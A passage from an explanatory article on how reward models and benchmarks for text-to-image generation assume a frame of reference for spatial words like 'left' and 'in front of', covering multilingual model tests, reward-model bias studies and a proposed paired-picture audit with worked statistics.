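3. The picture passes if the dog's centre is far enough to the left of the car's. The required distance grows with the size of the bounding boxes, so objects that largely overlap don't count.

GenEval covers only left, right, above and below, and measures all four on the flat image. *T2I-CompBench++* (Huang, Duan and colleagues, 2023) added "in front of", "behind" and "hidden by". For these, a second model estimates how far each part of the picture is from the camera. The benchmark averages the estimates for each object and, if the two bounding boxes overlap, counts the nearer object as the one in front. For left and right, it compares the objects' centres, as GenEval does. According to *InfSplign* (2025), the benchmark also checks whether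 the objects are farther apart horizontally or vertically, and whether they overlap.

Both methods began as tests, but developers soon used them for training. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned an image generator on its own pictures, giving more weight to those with higher scores. Others used GenEval's rule as the reward in reinforcement learning. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) studied a version of the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium trained this way, whose GenEval score had risen from 0.63 to 0.95. On prompts that asked for a position, a single picture from the trained model was correct 92% of the time, while people found a correct picture among eight from the untrained model for only 52% of these prompts. A generator trained on such a rule will therefore follow the rule's frame of reference consistently.

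### A dog beside a car and a ball by a box

Given the prompt "a dog to the left of a car", a generator might draw the car facing the viewer. The car's own left, which is also its driver's left, is then on the right of the image. If the image is 512 pixels wide and the car's centre is at 256, a person who uses the intrinsic frame might want the dog at 420. The rule requires a horizontal position well below 256, so the picture this person wants scores zero.

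If the car faces away from the viewer, its own left is also the left of the image, so one picture satisfies both readings. If it faces the right-hand edge of the image, its own left is the side hidden from the camera. A dog there would be level with the car or out of sight, and would fail again.

Suppose the prompt is "a ball in front of a box" and the plain box is three metres from the camera. A ball two metres from the camera passes, and one at four metres fails. The table shows the scores for both prompts.

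| Prompt | Reading | Where the object should go | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog to the left of a car that faces the viewer | Reflection or translation | Left of the image | 1 |
| | Rotation | Right of the image | 0 |
| | Intrinsic (the car's own left) | Right of the image | 0 |
| Ball in front of a plain box | Reflection or rotation | Near side | 1 |
| | Translation | Far side | 0 |

Only reflection passes both prompts. A designer who compares box centres for "left" and distances for "in front of" has therefore chosen reflection, probably without knowing there were alternatives.

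Reversing the depth rule for speakers who use translation would not make the scoring entirely fair to them. The box partly hides a ball on its far side, and object detectors often miss partly hidden objects, so a picture that is correct under translation could still lose its score.

Training then quickly removes the rarer reading. The usual algorithm generates a group of pictures for each prompt, often 24, subtracts the group's average reward from each picture's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose 23 pictures show the ball on the near side and score 1, while one shows it on the far side and scores 0. Each near-side picture then gets +0.2, and the far-side picture gets −4.8. The algorithm makes pictures with positive values more likely and pictures with negative values less likely, so it pushes hardest against the one picture that followed translation.

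### SpatialScore: training pairs made by changing the prompt

*Enhancing Spatial Understanding in Image Generation via Reward Modeling* (Tang, Feng and colleagues, February 2026) introduces a learned reward called SpatialScore, trained with the Bradley–Terry model on more than 80,000 pairs of pictures. For each pair, GPT-5 wrote a prompt about several objects and then a second version with at least one relation changed, such as "left" to "right". The same image generator drew both prompts, and the picture from the original prompt was treated as the winner without annotators choosing between them.

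Human reviewers then removed pairs in which the first picture clearly broke the original prompt or the second didn't differ from the first as intended. They could delete a pair but not reverse it. Suppose the generator draws the ball on the near side for "in front of" and on the far side for "behind". A reviewer who uses translation would think the wrong picture was marked as better, but could only delete the pair. The frame in the finished data therefore comes from how the image generators usually draw such prompts.

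Tang and colleagues don't state a frame of reference. Their scoring instruction is to rate from 0 to 10 how well the objects' relative positions match the prompt, and it doesn't specify whose left or front to use. Of the 12 example prompts they print, only one, about sunglasses and sandals on a towel, includes the phrase "From the viewer's perspective". Another describes a forklift parked in front of a stack of pallets, with a warning cone to its right. A forklift has its own right side, so if it faces the camera, the cone could go on either side of the image.

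Training with SpatialScore as the reward improved the image generator FLUX.1-dev on several tests. Its average SpatialScore rose from 2.18 to 7.81, as expected. Its accuracy on spatial relations in DPG-Bench, a separate benchmark, rose from 0.871 to 0.932. On GenEval's position prompts it rose from 0.19 to 0.37, although GenEval's rule wasn't used in training. This suggests that SpatialScore usually rewards placing an object on the left of the image when the prompt says "left". The SpatialScore of Qwen-Image, a stronger generator, rose less, from 6.74 to 8.25.

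SpatialScore picked the right picture in 95.8% of 365 test pairs, compared with 89.0% for GPT-5. But Tang and colleagues made the test pairs the same way as the training pairs. If the near side counts as the front in both sets, a reward model with that assumption built in will score well, and the test can't reveal the assumption.

### SpatialReward: measurements followed by a judgement

*SpatialReward* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, March 2026) takes a different approach. One model turns the prompt into a list of requirements. Specialised models then measure where the objects are in the picture, which way they face and how they rank in distance from the camera. A vision-language model reasons about these measurements and gives a score.

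Some of the requirements have exact formulas. An object's orientation passes if its measured angle is close enough to the angle that the prompt asks for. The depth score is

e^(−|actual rank − required rank|)

where the rank is the object's place in the order of distance. A ball in the required place scores 1, and a ball one place off scores 0.37. If the first model turns "in front of" into "nearest to the camera", the far-side ball gets 0.37. To train this model, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o write prompts for about 100,000 structured scene descriptions. The meaning of "in front of" could therefore come from the words GPT-4o chose for a given order of objects.

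SpatialReward has no formula for "left" and "right". The vision-language model receives the relation, the bounding boxes and the earlier scores, and determines whether the relation holds. Zhou and colleagues don't state whose left it should use, or define "in front of". Unlike GenEval, SpatialReward can measure which way a car faces, so it could in principle support the intrinsic reading. An auditor would need to check the vision-language model's instructions in the project's code, and test what required rank the first model produces for a few prompts containing "in front of".

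Training with SpatialReward raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's accuracy on GenEval's position prompts from 0.28 to 0.98. GenEval defines left as the left of the image, so the generator would probably not have reached 0.98 if SpatialReward had often given higher scores to pictures that used the car's own left. On SpatRelBench, a new benchmark by the same team, accuracy on three-dimensional relations rose from 0.36 to 0.55.

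FLUX.1-dev's GenEval position accuracy rose from 0.67 to 0.99. Tang and colleagues report a starting value of 0.19 for the same generator and category, so the gains in the two papers aren't directly comparable.

Zhou and colleagues also compared reward scores with people's judgements of 500 pictures. SpatialReward agreed with people on 79% of them, and the best of four other rewards agreed on 74%. Zhou and colleagues don't report separate figures for objects with fronts, where a disagreement over frames would most likely show up.

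### SpatialCritic: a reward model that chooses its own tools

In October 2026, Tan, Lin and colleagues described SpatialCritic, a vision-language model that compares two pictures, in *Getting Space Right*. It splits the prompt into claims, identifies which are uncertain, and checks those with object detectors, depth estimators or other tools. In training, it received +1 for choosing the right picture and −1 for the wrong one, with a small deduction for long reasoning.

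The 4,389 training pairs again came from original and altered prompts. A large vision-language model checked the pictures, and people then removed pairs that did not show the intended difference.

SpatialCritic treats depth as distance from the camera. One example prompt is "A palm tree is closer to the camera than a blue beach umbrella." This wording specifies the viewpoint, so English and Hausa speakers would presumably agree on which pictures fit. The phrase "in front of" doesn't specify a viewpoint, but if SpatialCritic handles it with the same depth check, it will treat the nearer object as the one in front.

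Of the three teams, only Tan and colleagues mention frames of reference. They gave the model that wrote their prompts a set of "reference-frame rules" for each scene. The full instructions are in an appendix, and an audit should start there. They also asked for unambiguous prompts and filtered out unclear ones. This makes the training labels more reliable, but it leaves few underspecified prompts in SpatialCritic's training data. When a user writes one, SpatialCritic may fall back on what it learned in earlier training.

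On a test of 5,572 pairs, SpatialCritic chose correctly 95.1% of the time and SpatialScore 87.5%. SpatialScore did better on positions on the flat image, scoring 86.1% to SpatialCritic's 81.0%, but SpatialCritic led on depth by 90.7% to 76.9%.

Tan and colleagues also trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with each reward, using the same algorithm. The table gives the generator's average over seven benchmark scores and its scores for two-dimensional and three-dimensional layout on one of those benchmarks.

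| Reward used in training | Average | 2D layout | 3D layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4 | 82.9 | 81.4 |
| GenEval | 51.9 | 43.6 | 38.7 |
| SpatialReward | 77.4 | 76.2 | 77.3 |
| SpatialScore | 80.8 | 92.1 | 78.7 |
| SpatialCritic | 81.9 | 93.3 | 85.3 |

Ordering the prompts from simple to complex raised SpatialCritic's average further, to 83.9. For a second generator, BAGEL, the average rose from 83.2 to 83.7 without this ordering and to 86.5 with it.

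GenEval's rule made results much worse outside its own short prompts, and SpatialReward's large gains did not carry over to these benchmarks. But another vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-235B, judged the pictures, and in the earlier test it was right on only 67.1% of position pairs and 68.5% of depth pairs. The table is therefore weak evidence about small differences in layout. It also can't show which frame a generator learned unless we know which frame the judge uses.

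Bhatnagar found a related problem when comparing the generator trained on GenEval's rule with the best of 16 pictures from the untrained one. A judge using a similar rule measured almost twice the gap that people saw in one check, while a vision-language judge measured none. Anyone testing a trained generator should therefore have people look at some of the pictures.

### Does a picture have one natural viewpoint?

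Designers could defend the camera's frame because a picture has only one viewpoint. Two people in a room may see a box from opposite sides, but everyone who looks at a photograph of it sees the same side on the left. English speakers also generally prefer the camera's viewpoint, and a person who asks for a tree to the left of a house is probably thinking about the image's layout. This is a good defence for English prompts about "left" and "right" and objects without fronts.

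It works less well for "in front of", because the camera determines who the viewer is but not whether that viewer uses reflection or translation.

Objects with fronts cause more trouble, and they are common in these benchmarks. One of Huang and colleagues' prompts is "a girl in front of a horse". Many English speakers would accept a picture of a horse from the side with the girl standing by its nose. But that picture fails, because the girl and the horse are about equally far from the camera and their bounding boxes barely overlap. A picture of the girl standing between the camera and the horse's flank would pass.

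*ComposeAnything* (2025) describes this depth-based score as inaccurate and too harsh, citing a case in which human ratings rose by 3.6 points while the score fell slightly. The paper attributes this to the depth estimates and bounding boxes, though readings based on an object's own front could also contribute. It replaces the score with one from GPT-4.1, which is asked to give 0 for a wrong relation, 1 for an ambiguous one and 2 for a correct one. A score of 1 is for pictures in which the relation is unclear, so it wouldn't necessarily help with a clear picture of a girl at a horse's nose.

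GenEval's verdicts matched annotators' 83% of the time, close to the 88% at which annotators matched each other. This agreement shows that the program can locate objects, but not that people mean the camera's left when they write "to the left of a car" in a prompt. Ghosh and colleagues asked annotators how the two objects were placed horizontally and vertically, which already points them to the flat image. In the marble and ladybird experiment by Coventry and colleagues, about half of the German speakers used the ladybird's own front when they had no cue.

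The frames can be separated. Goyal, Yang and colleagues (2020) built Rel3D, a dataset of more than 27,000 images of spatial relations, with separate labels for "to the left of" and "to the left of (wrt you)", where "wrt" means "with respect to". They did the same for "in front of". A reward built on such labels could at least record which relation it had checked. FoREST, a benchmark for frames of reference, instead converts relations to the camera's view before scoring pictures, because the scoring program assumes that view.

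The defence is weakest for prompts in other languages. The camera is in the same place whatever the language, but nearly half of the Japanese speakers surveyed used translation, so many Japanese speakers who prompt for a ball "in front of" a box would mean the far side. Tamil speakers who use rotation would want "left" and "right" reversed. A Kuuk Thaayorre speaker would use a compass term, and the positions of two bounding boxes can't show whether a dog is north of a car. None of the three 2026 papers reports results by prompt language.

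When the designers don't state the frame, an auditor can find it by scoring a few pictures. The auditor takes a picture of a dog beside a car that faces the camera, flips it horizontally to put the dog on the other side, and scores both versions against "a dog to the left of a car". The auditor then does the same with a car that faces away. A reward that uses the camera's frame will give a higher score to the version with the dog on the left of the image both times. One that uses the car's own left will score the dog higher on the right of the image when the car faces the camera, and on the left when it faces away. The ball and box example requires one picture for each side of the box, taken from high enough that the box never hides the ball. Repeating the test with prompts in Japanese or Hausa would show whether the higher-scoring side changes with the language.

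## Testing which convention a trained model follows

In the basic test of a vision-language model's or image reward model's convention, an auditor keeps the instruction fixed, changes only which side of the box the ball is on, and sees which image the model prefers. A model that prefers the near side may take "in front of" to mean the near side, but it may also be unable to tell the two sides apart, or favour images in which the ball looks large. Most published tests examine models that answer questions, so their results apply only indirectly to reward models.

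### COMFORT: a ball at 36 positions

Lee and colleagues call their test COMFORT, the Consistent Multilingual Frame of Reference Test. They made the pictures with 3D software, which let them place each object exactly. In the simpler set, a red ball moves around a blue ball in steps of 10 degrees, giving 36 pictures. The team repeated this sequence with other colours, sizes and camera positions, and with an extra object in the scene. Neither ball has a front, so this set tests whether a model uses reflection, translation or rotation. With 36 pictures in each of five versions, and four relations (left, right, in front and behind), the set contains 720 questions in English.

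In the larger set, a basketball moves around one of ten objects that have fronts, such as a horse, a sofa or a laptop, while a woman stands nearby. The object and the woman face sideways, so their viewpoints differ from the camera's. Each question comes in four wordings. One gives no viewpoint, as in "Is the basketball to the left of the car?" The others begin "From the camera's viewpoint", "From the woman's viewpoint" or "From the car's viewpoint". The set has 57,600 questions. The simpler set always uses the camera wording, which specifies the viewer but not whether to use reflection, translation or rotation.

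Counting correct answers would not work well, because these models tend to say "yes". Lee and colleagues count a direction as correct when the ball is less than 90 degrees away from it, which is true of 17 of the 36 positions. A model that always says "yes" is therefore right 47.2% of the time, and three of the nine models scored exactly that. So the team also looked at the probability each model gave to "yes" as opposed to "no". They stretched these probabilities to run from 0 to 1 and compared them with an ideal curve:

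ideal probability of "yes" = (1 + cos θ) / 2

Here θ is the angle between the ball's position and the exact direction. The ideal curve is 1 when the ball is exactly in front, 0.5 when it is directly to the side and 0 when it is behind. The error is the root-mean-square difference between the model's curve and the ideal curve, multiplied by 100. "Front" or "left" is in a different place under each of the three readings, so one set of answers produces three errors, and the reading with the smallest error fits best. Random answers give an error of about 46.

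| Model | Reflection | Translation | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM-XComposer2 | 20.0 | 47.3 | 50.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 20.7 | 34.5 | 49.0 |
| MiniCPM-V | 22.4 | 44.0 | 49.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 25.7 | 43.4 | 43.2 |
| GPT-4o | 27.4 | 49.7 | 55.5 |
| GLaMM | 33.0 | 39.5 | 47.9 |
| InstructBLIP-13B | 43.0 | 44.0 | 42.3 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 43.9 | 40.5 | 44.2 |
| mBLIP-BLOOMZ | 52.1 | 52.3 | 50.5 |

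The reflection convention best fits six of the nine models, as it does most English speakers. The other three don't clearly follow any one convention. They also did badly in at least one of the two sets when Lee and colleagues tested whether they could detect particular objects in the picture, so they may not have recognized enough of the scene to apply any convention.

A model's probabilities can show a preference that its answers don't. In the detailed results, LLaVA-1.5-7B scores 47.2% for every direction under every reading, as a model that always says "yes" would. But its probability of "yes" changes as the ball moves, and the pattern fits reflection much better than the other readings.

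When the objects had fronts and no viewpoint was stated, the same six models' answers best matched the camera's viewpoint. GPT-4o's error was 35.1 for the camera's viewpoint, 50.9 for the object's own and 51.3 for the woman's. The closer match to the camera's viewpoint came mostly from "left" and "right". For "behind", the error was slightly lower for the object's own viewpoint (36.7) than for the camera's (38.3).

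The models did poorly when the question named a viewpoint other than the camera's. GPT-4o was right 78% of the time from the camera's viewpoint, 53% from the object's and 49% from the woman's, where guessing would give about 50%. The other models were also close to chance from the object's and the woman's viewpoints. Their preference for the camera's viewpoint is therefore hard to call a convention, because a person who habitually says "left" from their own viewpoint can usually work out someone else's left when asked, and these models mostly couldn't. Lee and colleagues suspect the cause is training on internet images, since people naturally describe a picture on a screen from where they sit as viewers.

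### GPT-4o in Tamil and Hausa

Lee and colleagues then tested GPT-4o in 109 languages. They began with 132 languages that Google Translate supports and removed 23 because the model failed to answer "yes" or "no" or the translated questions failed a back-translation check. To save computation, they used only the four exact directions. They showed objects with fronts and did not state a viewpoint.

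| Reading, from the camera's viewpoint | English | Tamil | Hausa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection | 35.8 | 40.4 | 41.0 |
| Translation | 53.7 | 51.1 | 53.0 |
| Rotation | 57.3 | 55.2 | 56.1 |

Reflection fits best in all three languages, although Tamil conventionally uses rotation and Hausa uses translation, according to the literature that Lee and colleagues cite. The model's answers also favored a relative frame in nearly all the other languages, except for some, such as Konkani, Kurdish and Amharic, in which they were close to random.

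With only four positions, it is hard to get an error much lower than 35.8. The ideal probability for a ball directly to the side is 0.5, so a model that follows reflection perfectly but always gives a firm yes or no would have an error of about 35. A model whose probabilities stayed near 0.5 throughout would also have an error of about 35, but for every reading. The differences between the readings' errors are therefore more informative than the size of the errors. Translation's error exceeds reflection's by 18 points in English, 11 in Tamil and 12 in Hausa, so GPT-4o leans towards reflection in all three languages but less strongly in Tamil and Hausa.

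Lee and colleagues conclude that English conventions may be overriding those of other languages. They point out that developers often train multilingual models on machine-translated captions. A literal Hausa translation of the caption "a ball in front of a box" would carry the English convention into the training data.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence has several weaknesses. The questions were machine-translated, and back-translation can miss a change of convention. The human conventions come from earlier studies and assign one variant to each language, although surveys elsewhere have found that speakers of the same language differ. Lee and colleagues note that Hausa speakers can also use the English-like reading, though they generally favour it less. The objects had fronts, which makes some people switch to an intrinsic frame, so a plain box would have been a better test.

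The multilingual test also lacked a control question with a stated viewpoint. GPT-4o could barely use another viewpoint in English, so its answers in Hausa may reflect the only viewpoint it could use reliably. GPT-4o is also a 2024 model, and later models may behave differently.

### Wording can change the frame

*FoREST* (Premsri and Kordjamshidi, 2025) shows how easily a test can create the preference it seems to find. It tests language models with written descriptions instead of pictures. In one, a cat is to the right of a dog that faces the camera, and the model must say where the cat is from the camera's perspective. The answer is "right" if the description uses the camera's frame and "left" if it uses the dog's. The scoring accepts both answers and records which frame each one implies.

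The table shows the share of answers that implied a relative frame, for objects that have a front but cannot contain anything, such as a cow. Each range covers four prompting methods.

| Model | Question asks for the camera's perspective | Question asks for the object's perspective |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26–84% | 16–34% |
| Qwen2-72B | 67–97% | 8–21% |
| Llama3-70B | 48–59% | 60–61% |

Qwen2-72B almost always seemed to use a relative frame when the question mentioned the camera and an intrinsic frame when it mentioned the object, even though the descriptions were the same. The model may have been repeating the direction word from the description. If the description contains "right" and the model answers "right", the answer counts as using whichever frame the question names. An auditor should avoid items that a model can answer by copying a word, and should compare several wordings before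 concluding that the model follows a convention.

Another reason for caution is that GPT-4o's relative share with the camera question was 84% under one prompting method and 26% under another. A single figure for "GPT-4o's preferred frame" would mostly reflect the tester's choice of prompt.

### "This" and "that" in English and Chinese

Demonstratives, such as "this" and "that", also depend on where people are. They give a fairer test of whether models follow different conventions in different languages when researchers ask people the same questions as the models. Wang, Chersoni and Huang (2026) asked 160 English speakers and 160 Chinese speakers these questions in *Do LLMs Capture Embodied Cognition and Cultural Variation?*.

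In one scene, Ava and Irie stand at opposite ends of a long table with three plates of fruit, one near each woman and one in the middle. The participant plays Ava. One of the women says "Eat this plate" or "Eat that plate", and the participant has to say which fruit is left. Other questions added words such as "my" and "your". Only 40 people per language answered the questions that relied on "this" and "that" alone.

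Wang and colleagues put the same questions to five models available in November 2025, running each model ten times. The table shows how often people and one of the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave the expected reading. An answer counts as the expected reading if it named one remaining end plate, with or without the middle one.

| Speaker and word | Expected plate | English speakers | Chinese speakers | Gemini, English | Gemini, Chinese |
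|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant says "this" | Near the participant | 76.5% | 85.0% | 64% | 68% |
| Participant says "that" | Near the other person | 81.5% | 52.5% | 58% | 62% |
| Other person says "this" | Near the other person | 62.5% | 86.0% | 40% | 40% |
| Other person says "that" | Near the participant | 64.0% | 53.5% | 38% | 44% |

English speakers were less reliable when the other person was speaking, while Chinese speakers were less reliable with "that". Gemini's results were nearly the same in both languages. When the participant said "that", 44.5% of Chinese speakers' answers implied the plate near the participant, compared with only 2% of Gemini's answers in Chinese.

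Some of the unexpected human answers may be mistakes, because participants had to work out what was left instead of pointing to a plate. Even with "this" and no change of perspective, 17.5% of English answers implied the plate at the far end.

The models also often answered, wrongly, that all three plates still had fruit on them, although someone had just eaten the fruit on one. They made this error between 12% and 84% of the time, depending on the model, language and question, compared with at most 1% for people. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the models might have been choosing a cautious answer, but argue that a model that understood the contrast would not choose that one. Either way, those answers don't show which convention a model follows. Counting them as disagreement with Chinese speakers would confuse failure at the task with following English usage.

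### Demonstratives in pictures, and rooms described in words

Watanabe, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Multilingual Ability to Use Spatial Deictic Expressions in Vision-Language Models*, tested how models use demonstratives in Japanese, Korean, English and Chinese. They made 60 images of a long desk with a disk on it, placed 0.25, 1.5 or 2.75 metres from the viewer. The model had to name the coloured shape on the disk with a phrase such as "this red circle". They then compared the probability the model assigned to each demonstrative with people's choices at similar distances in an earlier experiment.

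Japanese speakers mostly used *kono* for the nearest disk, *sono* for the middle one and *ano* for the farthest. None of the four models followed that sequence. Qwen3-VL 32B favoured *kono* at every distance, and the other three favoured *sono* at every distance. Fifteen combinations of model and language had enough data for an average. Only two of them, Qwen3-VL 8B in English and Qwen3-VL 32B in Chinese, came closer to people's choices than a program that chose each demonstrative equally often.

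Many answers were unusable because the model named the wrong colour or shape or ignored the format. The number of usable images ranged from 12 to 50 out of 60, and Watanabe and colleagues used only one prompt. They wrote it in English and translated it with Gemini, but the literal Japanese and Korean versions offered only two of each language's three demonstratives, so the researchers added the missing ones. Without that correction, the translation would have imposed the English two-way distinction on the models before they answered.

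The problem of competence is more extreme when the whole scene is described in words. In *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?*, Pan, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models in eight languages on MentalMap, a benchmark built from 100 simulated houses. In English, DeepSeek-V4-Flash correctly answered about 89% of simple questions about objects, but only about a quarter of questions that required a change of viewpoint. Every model scored less than half as well on viewpoint questions as on simple ones, except in a few cases where scores on the simple questions were also low.

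Native speakers who saw a sample of the same text, without pen and paper, got none of the viewpoint questions right in any of the eight languages. There were as few as three people per language, so the exact figure means little, but the result suggests that the questions required people to remember too much. They would be a poor test of which convention anyone follows.

Pan and colleagues also give each language a typical frame and list Japanese as intrinsic, but Majid and colleagues had classified it as a language whose speakers prefer the relative frame for small objects. An auditor should measure the human convention for the particular task instead of taking a label from a benchmark.

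### Whose opinions reward models match

These tests examine models that answer questions, but a reward model could differ from the model it trains, so an auditor needs to look at the reward model's scores directly. Researchers have done this for opinions, cultural knowledge and language, and their methods also apply to the ball and the box.

In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Yang (2025) tested seven public reward models on 493 questions from American opinion surveys. Yang used each model to score every possible answer to a question, then converted the scores into percentages with the same exponential rule that the Bradley–Terry model uses for two answers. Yang then compared these percentages with the answers of 60 demographic groups, rating the match from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect).

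The reward models differed widely in how well they matched people overall. On a second dataset of conversations from a wider range of people, the match with all respondents together ranged from 0.73 to 0.93. However, the models tended to match the same groups best. The average correlation between the models' rankings of the survey groups was 0.67, and the best-matched groups included people from the American South and people with less formal education.

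The overall match depends partly on the spread of a model's scores. Suppose a reward model scores two answers 2 and 0, which corresponds to 88% and 12%. Dividing both scores by ten gives 55% and 45% without changing which answer is ahead. If the public is split 55 to 45, the second set of scores looks like a perfect match. A high overall match can therefore mean that a model barely distinguishes the answers, so the ranking of groups is safer evidence than the match value.

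The size of the gap between answers' scores affects the result of reinforcement learning, along with their ranking, so an auditor should record both. Yang, by contrast, argues that only the ranking matters for training a language model.

Yang also tested whether a reward model would match a group's opinions more closely if the prompt described a member of that group. Across 180 descriptions and three ways of writing them, the effects were small, and most models matched the target group better without the description. Adding "the user speaks Hausa" to the ball instruction may therefore have little effect on a reward model's scores. The tested models date from 2023, so the sentence is worth trying on a newer one.

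Another of Yang's tests included questions whose correct answer could be "unknown". One reward model never gave that answer the highest score, while another tended to prefer it. An auditor could check for similar tendencies by adding a third answer to the ball test, one that asks which side the user means.

### Scores that change with the language

*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces CARB, a benchmark of 8,576 prompts about ten cultures, covering everyday knowledge, values, safety and language. For each prompt, a reward model has to pick the right answer out of four, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The best model averaged 76.5%, and the best of those that output a single score averaged 73.0%.

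Zhang and colleagues edited answers about Arabic, Chinese and Spanish culture to find out what reward models' scores depended on. They changed the central cultural fact in some answers. In others, they kept the fact but removed the name of the culture, rephrased the sentence or translated it. The strongest models' scores changed most when the fact changed, while weaker models' scores changed more with the edits that should not have mattered.

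They also translated each answer into ten languages but left the prompt unchanged. The consistency of the scores varied with the reward model and the prompt's language, and two of the models tended to favour English. For the ball instruction, an auditor should therefore keep the prompt and both answers in the same language. Otherwise a preference for English text could look like a preference for the near side.

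Zhang and colleagues tested whether their benchmark, CARB, predicted the results of training. They trained the same language model with each of 17 reward models and tested the resulting models on cultural questions. CARB scores explained more than 60% of the variation in the results, while scores on M-RewardBench, a general benchmark translated from English, explained less than 10%. A good score on translated English questions is therefore weak evidence that a reward model handles local conventions.

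CARB assumes that each cultural question has one best answer. That may suit a question about a holiday, but not one about "in front of" in Japanese, because speakers are almost evenly divided on what it means.

Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, found a different problem when they tested four reward models and four language models acting as judges in 23 languages. The models tended to give the same questions and answers higher scores in languages with less text on the internet. The translations were professional and had been checked by people. Among the reward models, the rank correlation between a language's share of web pages and its average score was −0.81.

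Comparing two answers in the same language hides differences in how evaluators score across languages. The evaluators often picked the better answer more than 90% of the time, but when a single pass mark was used for all languages, the share of answers that passed differed by as much as 43 percentage points between languages. One reward model scored a poor answer about free speech at −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian, although it ranked that answer below the better one in both languages.

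An auditor should therefore compare the gap between the near and far sides' scores in each language, not the near side's score in English with its score in Hausa. Suppose a model gives the near and far sides 1.0 and 0.2 in English, and 2.5 and 1.7 in Hausa. The Hausa scores are higher, but the gap is 0.8 in both languages, so the preference for the near side is the same. Using the gap removes any bonus that both answers receive for being in Hausa. It does not correct for a model spreading its scores more widely in one language, which is a reason to report how often each side scores higher as well as the average gap.

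### An audit with paired answers

An auditor can combine these methods into a test that needs only the ability to score prompts and answers:

1. Make about 200 pairs of pictures, using various plain objects and backgrounds. The two pictures in a pair should differ only in whether the ball is on the near or the far side. The camera should be high enough to show the whole ball in both.
2. Score both pictures against "Put the ball in front of the box" and record the gap, r(near) − r(far).
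3. Score the same pictures against "Put the ball on the side of the box nearest to us" and "Put the ball on the side of the box farthest from us".
4. Score them against "Put the ball next to the box", which both pictures satisfy equally well.
5. Repeat the test with "behind", and with prompts that native speakers have written in each language of interest.

For a reward model that reads only text, two short sentences can replace the pictures. They should be the same length and differ only in whether they use "nearest" or "farthest". The prompt should state where the speaker and the box are.

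The stated-side prompts in step 3 control for competence, which the Hausa test did not do. The table shows how to interpret the most likely patterns.

| Told "nearest" | Told "farthest" | Told "in front of" | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers near | Prefers far | Prefers near | Takes "in front of" to mean the near side |
| Prefers near | Prefers far | Prefers far | Takes "in front of" to mean the far side |
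| Prefers near | Prefers near | Prefers near | Favours near-side pictures whatever the prompt |
| No clear preference | No clear preference | Either | Cannot distinguish the pictures, or ignores the position |

The neutral prompt in step 4 measures how much higher the model scores one picture for reasons unrelated to the words "in front of", such as a ball looking larger on the near side. If the average score gap is 0.9 for "in front of" and 0.7 for "next to", only about 0.2 of the gap comes from the words "in front of". The "behind" prompts are another check, because a model that follows reflection or translation should score the other picture higher when "behind" replaces "in front of".

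The auditor needs diagonal positions to separate all three relative readings. The auditor makes four pictures, one with the ball at each corner of the box, and has the reward model score them against "in front of the box and to the right". Each reading predicts a different corner, and none predicts the far left corner, so a model that often prefers it is probably making mistakes. To trace a full curve like the one in COMFORT, the auditor can give the reward model a picture and a yes-or-no question, then have it score the answers "Yes" and "No".

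For other languages, writing new items is better than translating the English ones. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) describes spatial tasks built separately in English, Chinese and Arabic to keep the reasoning the same and the wording natural. It reports that performance depended moderately on the language. Native speakers should also answer the auditor's items, to catch unnatural wording and to provide the human shares for comparison.

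### Reading the result

Suppose the reward model prefers the near side in 150 of 200 pairs, or 75%. If the pairs are independent, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 200) = 0.06

so the share is 75%, plus or minus 6 percentage points. That rules out an even split. Halving the margin would take about 800 pairs.

Pairs that share an object are not fully independent, however. If the 200 pairs come from 20 objects with ten backgrounds each, and results for the same object have a correlation of 0.3, the margin grows to about 12 points. Using more objects is therefore better than using more backgrounds.

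The auditor should also separately analyze the pairs for which the model passed both stated-side controls. If it passed them for 170 pairs and prefers the near side in 140 of those, the near-side share is 82%. The remaining 30 pairs provide little evidence about the model's convention.

The 75% is a share of pictures, so it is not directly comparable with the share of people who mean the near side. A reward model that had learned perfectly from the even mix of German and Japanese annotators, 68.4% of whose choices favour the near side, would score the near side 0.77 higher in every pair and so prefer it 100% of the time. A result of 75% means that the preference changes with the objects or backgrounds, which an annotator's convention would not explain by itself.

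A better comparison uses the size of each gap. The Bradley–Terry formula converts a gap of 0.77, for example, into a predicted near-side share of 68%. The auditor averages this predicted share over all pairs and compares the result with the measured human share. If the average were 90% for both German and Japanese prompts, it would be close to the 93% of Germans who mean the near side but far above the 44% of Japanese speakers who do.

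This conversion assumes that the scores are still on the scale the Bradley–Terry formula used in training. Developers sometimes rescale scores afterwards, and a model may be overconfident even if they don't. To check the conversion, an auditor can group comparisons the model has not seen by predicted share. Where the model predicts about 70%, annotators should have chosen the answer it favours about 70% of the time.

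### Separating annotators from pretraining

Even a clear result does not show where the convention came from. A reward model usually starts as a language model trained on a vast amount of text, much of it in English, so it may have favored the near side before it was trained on any annotator's judgments.

COMFORT provides some evidence that a model can follow the English convention without being trained with a reward model. Lee and colleagues list LLaVA-1.5 and InternLM-XComposer2 as models that developers fine-tuned on examples without later reinforcement learning, and both clearly fitted reflection, the English convention. However, they may have picked it up indirectly from text written by other trained models.

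An experiment could separate the influence of the annotators from that of the base model. The researcher would first keep the base model fixed and train two reward models, one on labels from annotators who mean the near side and one on labels from annotators who mean the far side, then keep the annotators fixed and change the base model. The table shows invented results, given as the predicted share choosing the near side.

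| | Near-side annotators | Far-side annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Base model trained mostly on English | 95% | 30% |
| Base model trained mostly on Japanese | 85% | 10% |

Changing the annotators lowers the share by 65 points with the English base model and by 75 with the Japanese one, or 70 on average. Changing the base model lowers it by 10 and 20 points, or 15 on average. In this example, the annotators matter much more than the base model, though the base model also has some effect.

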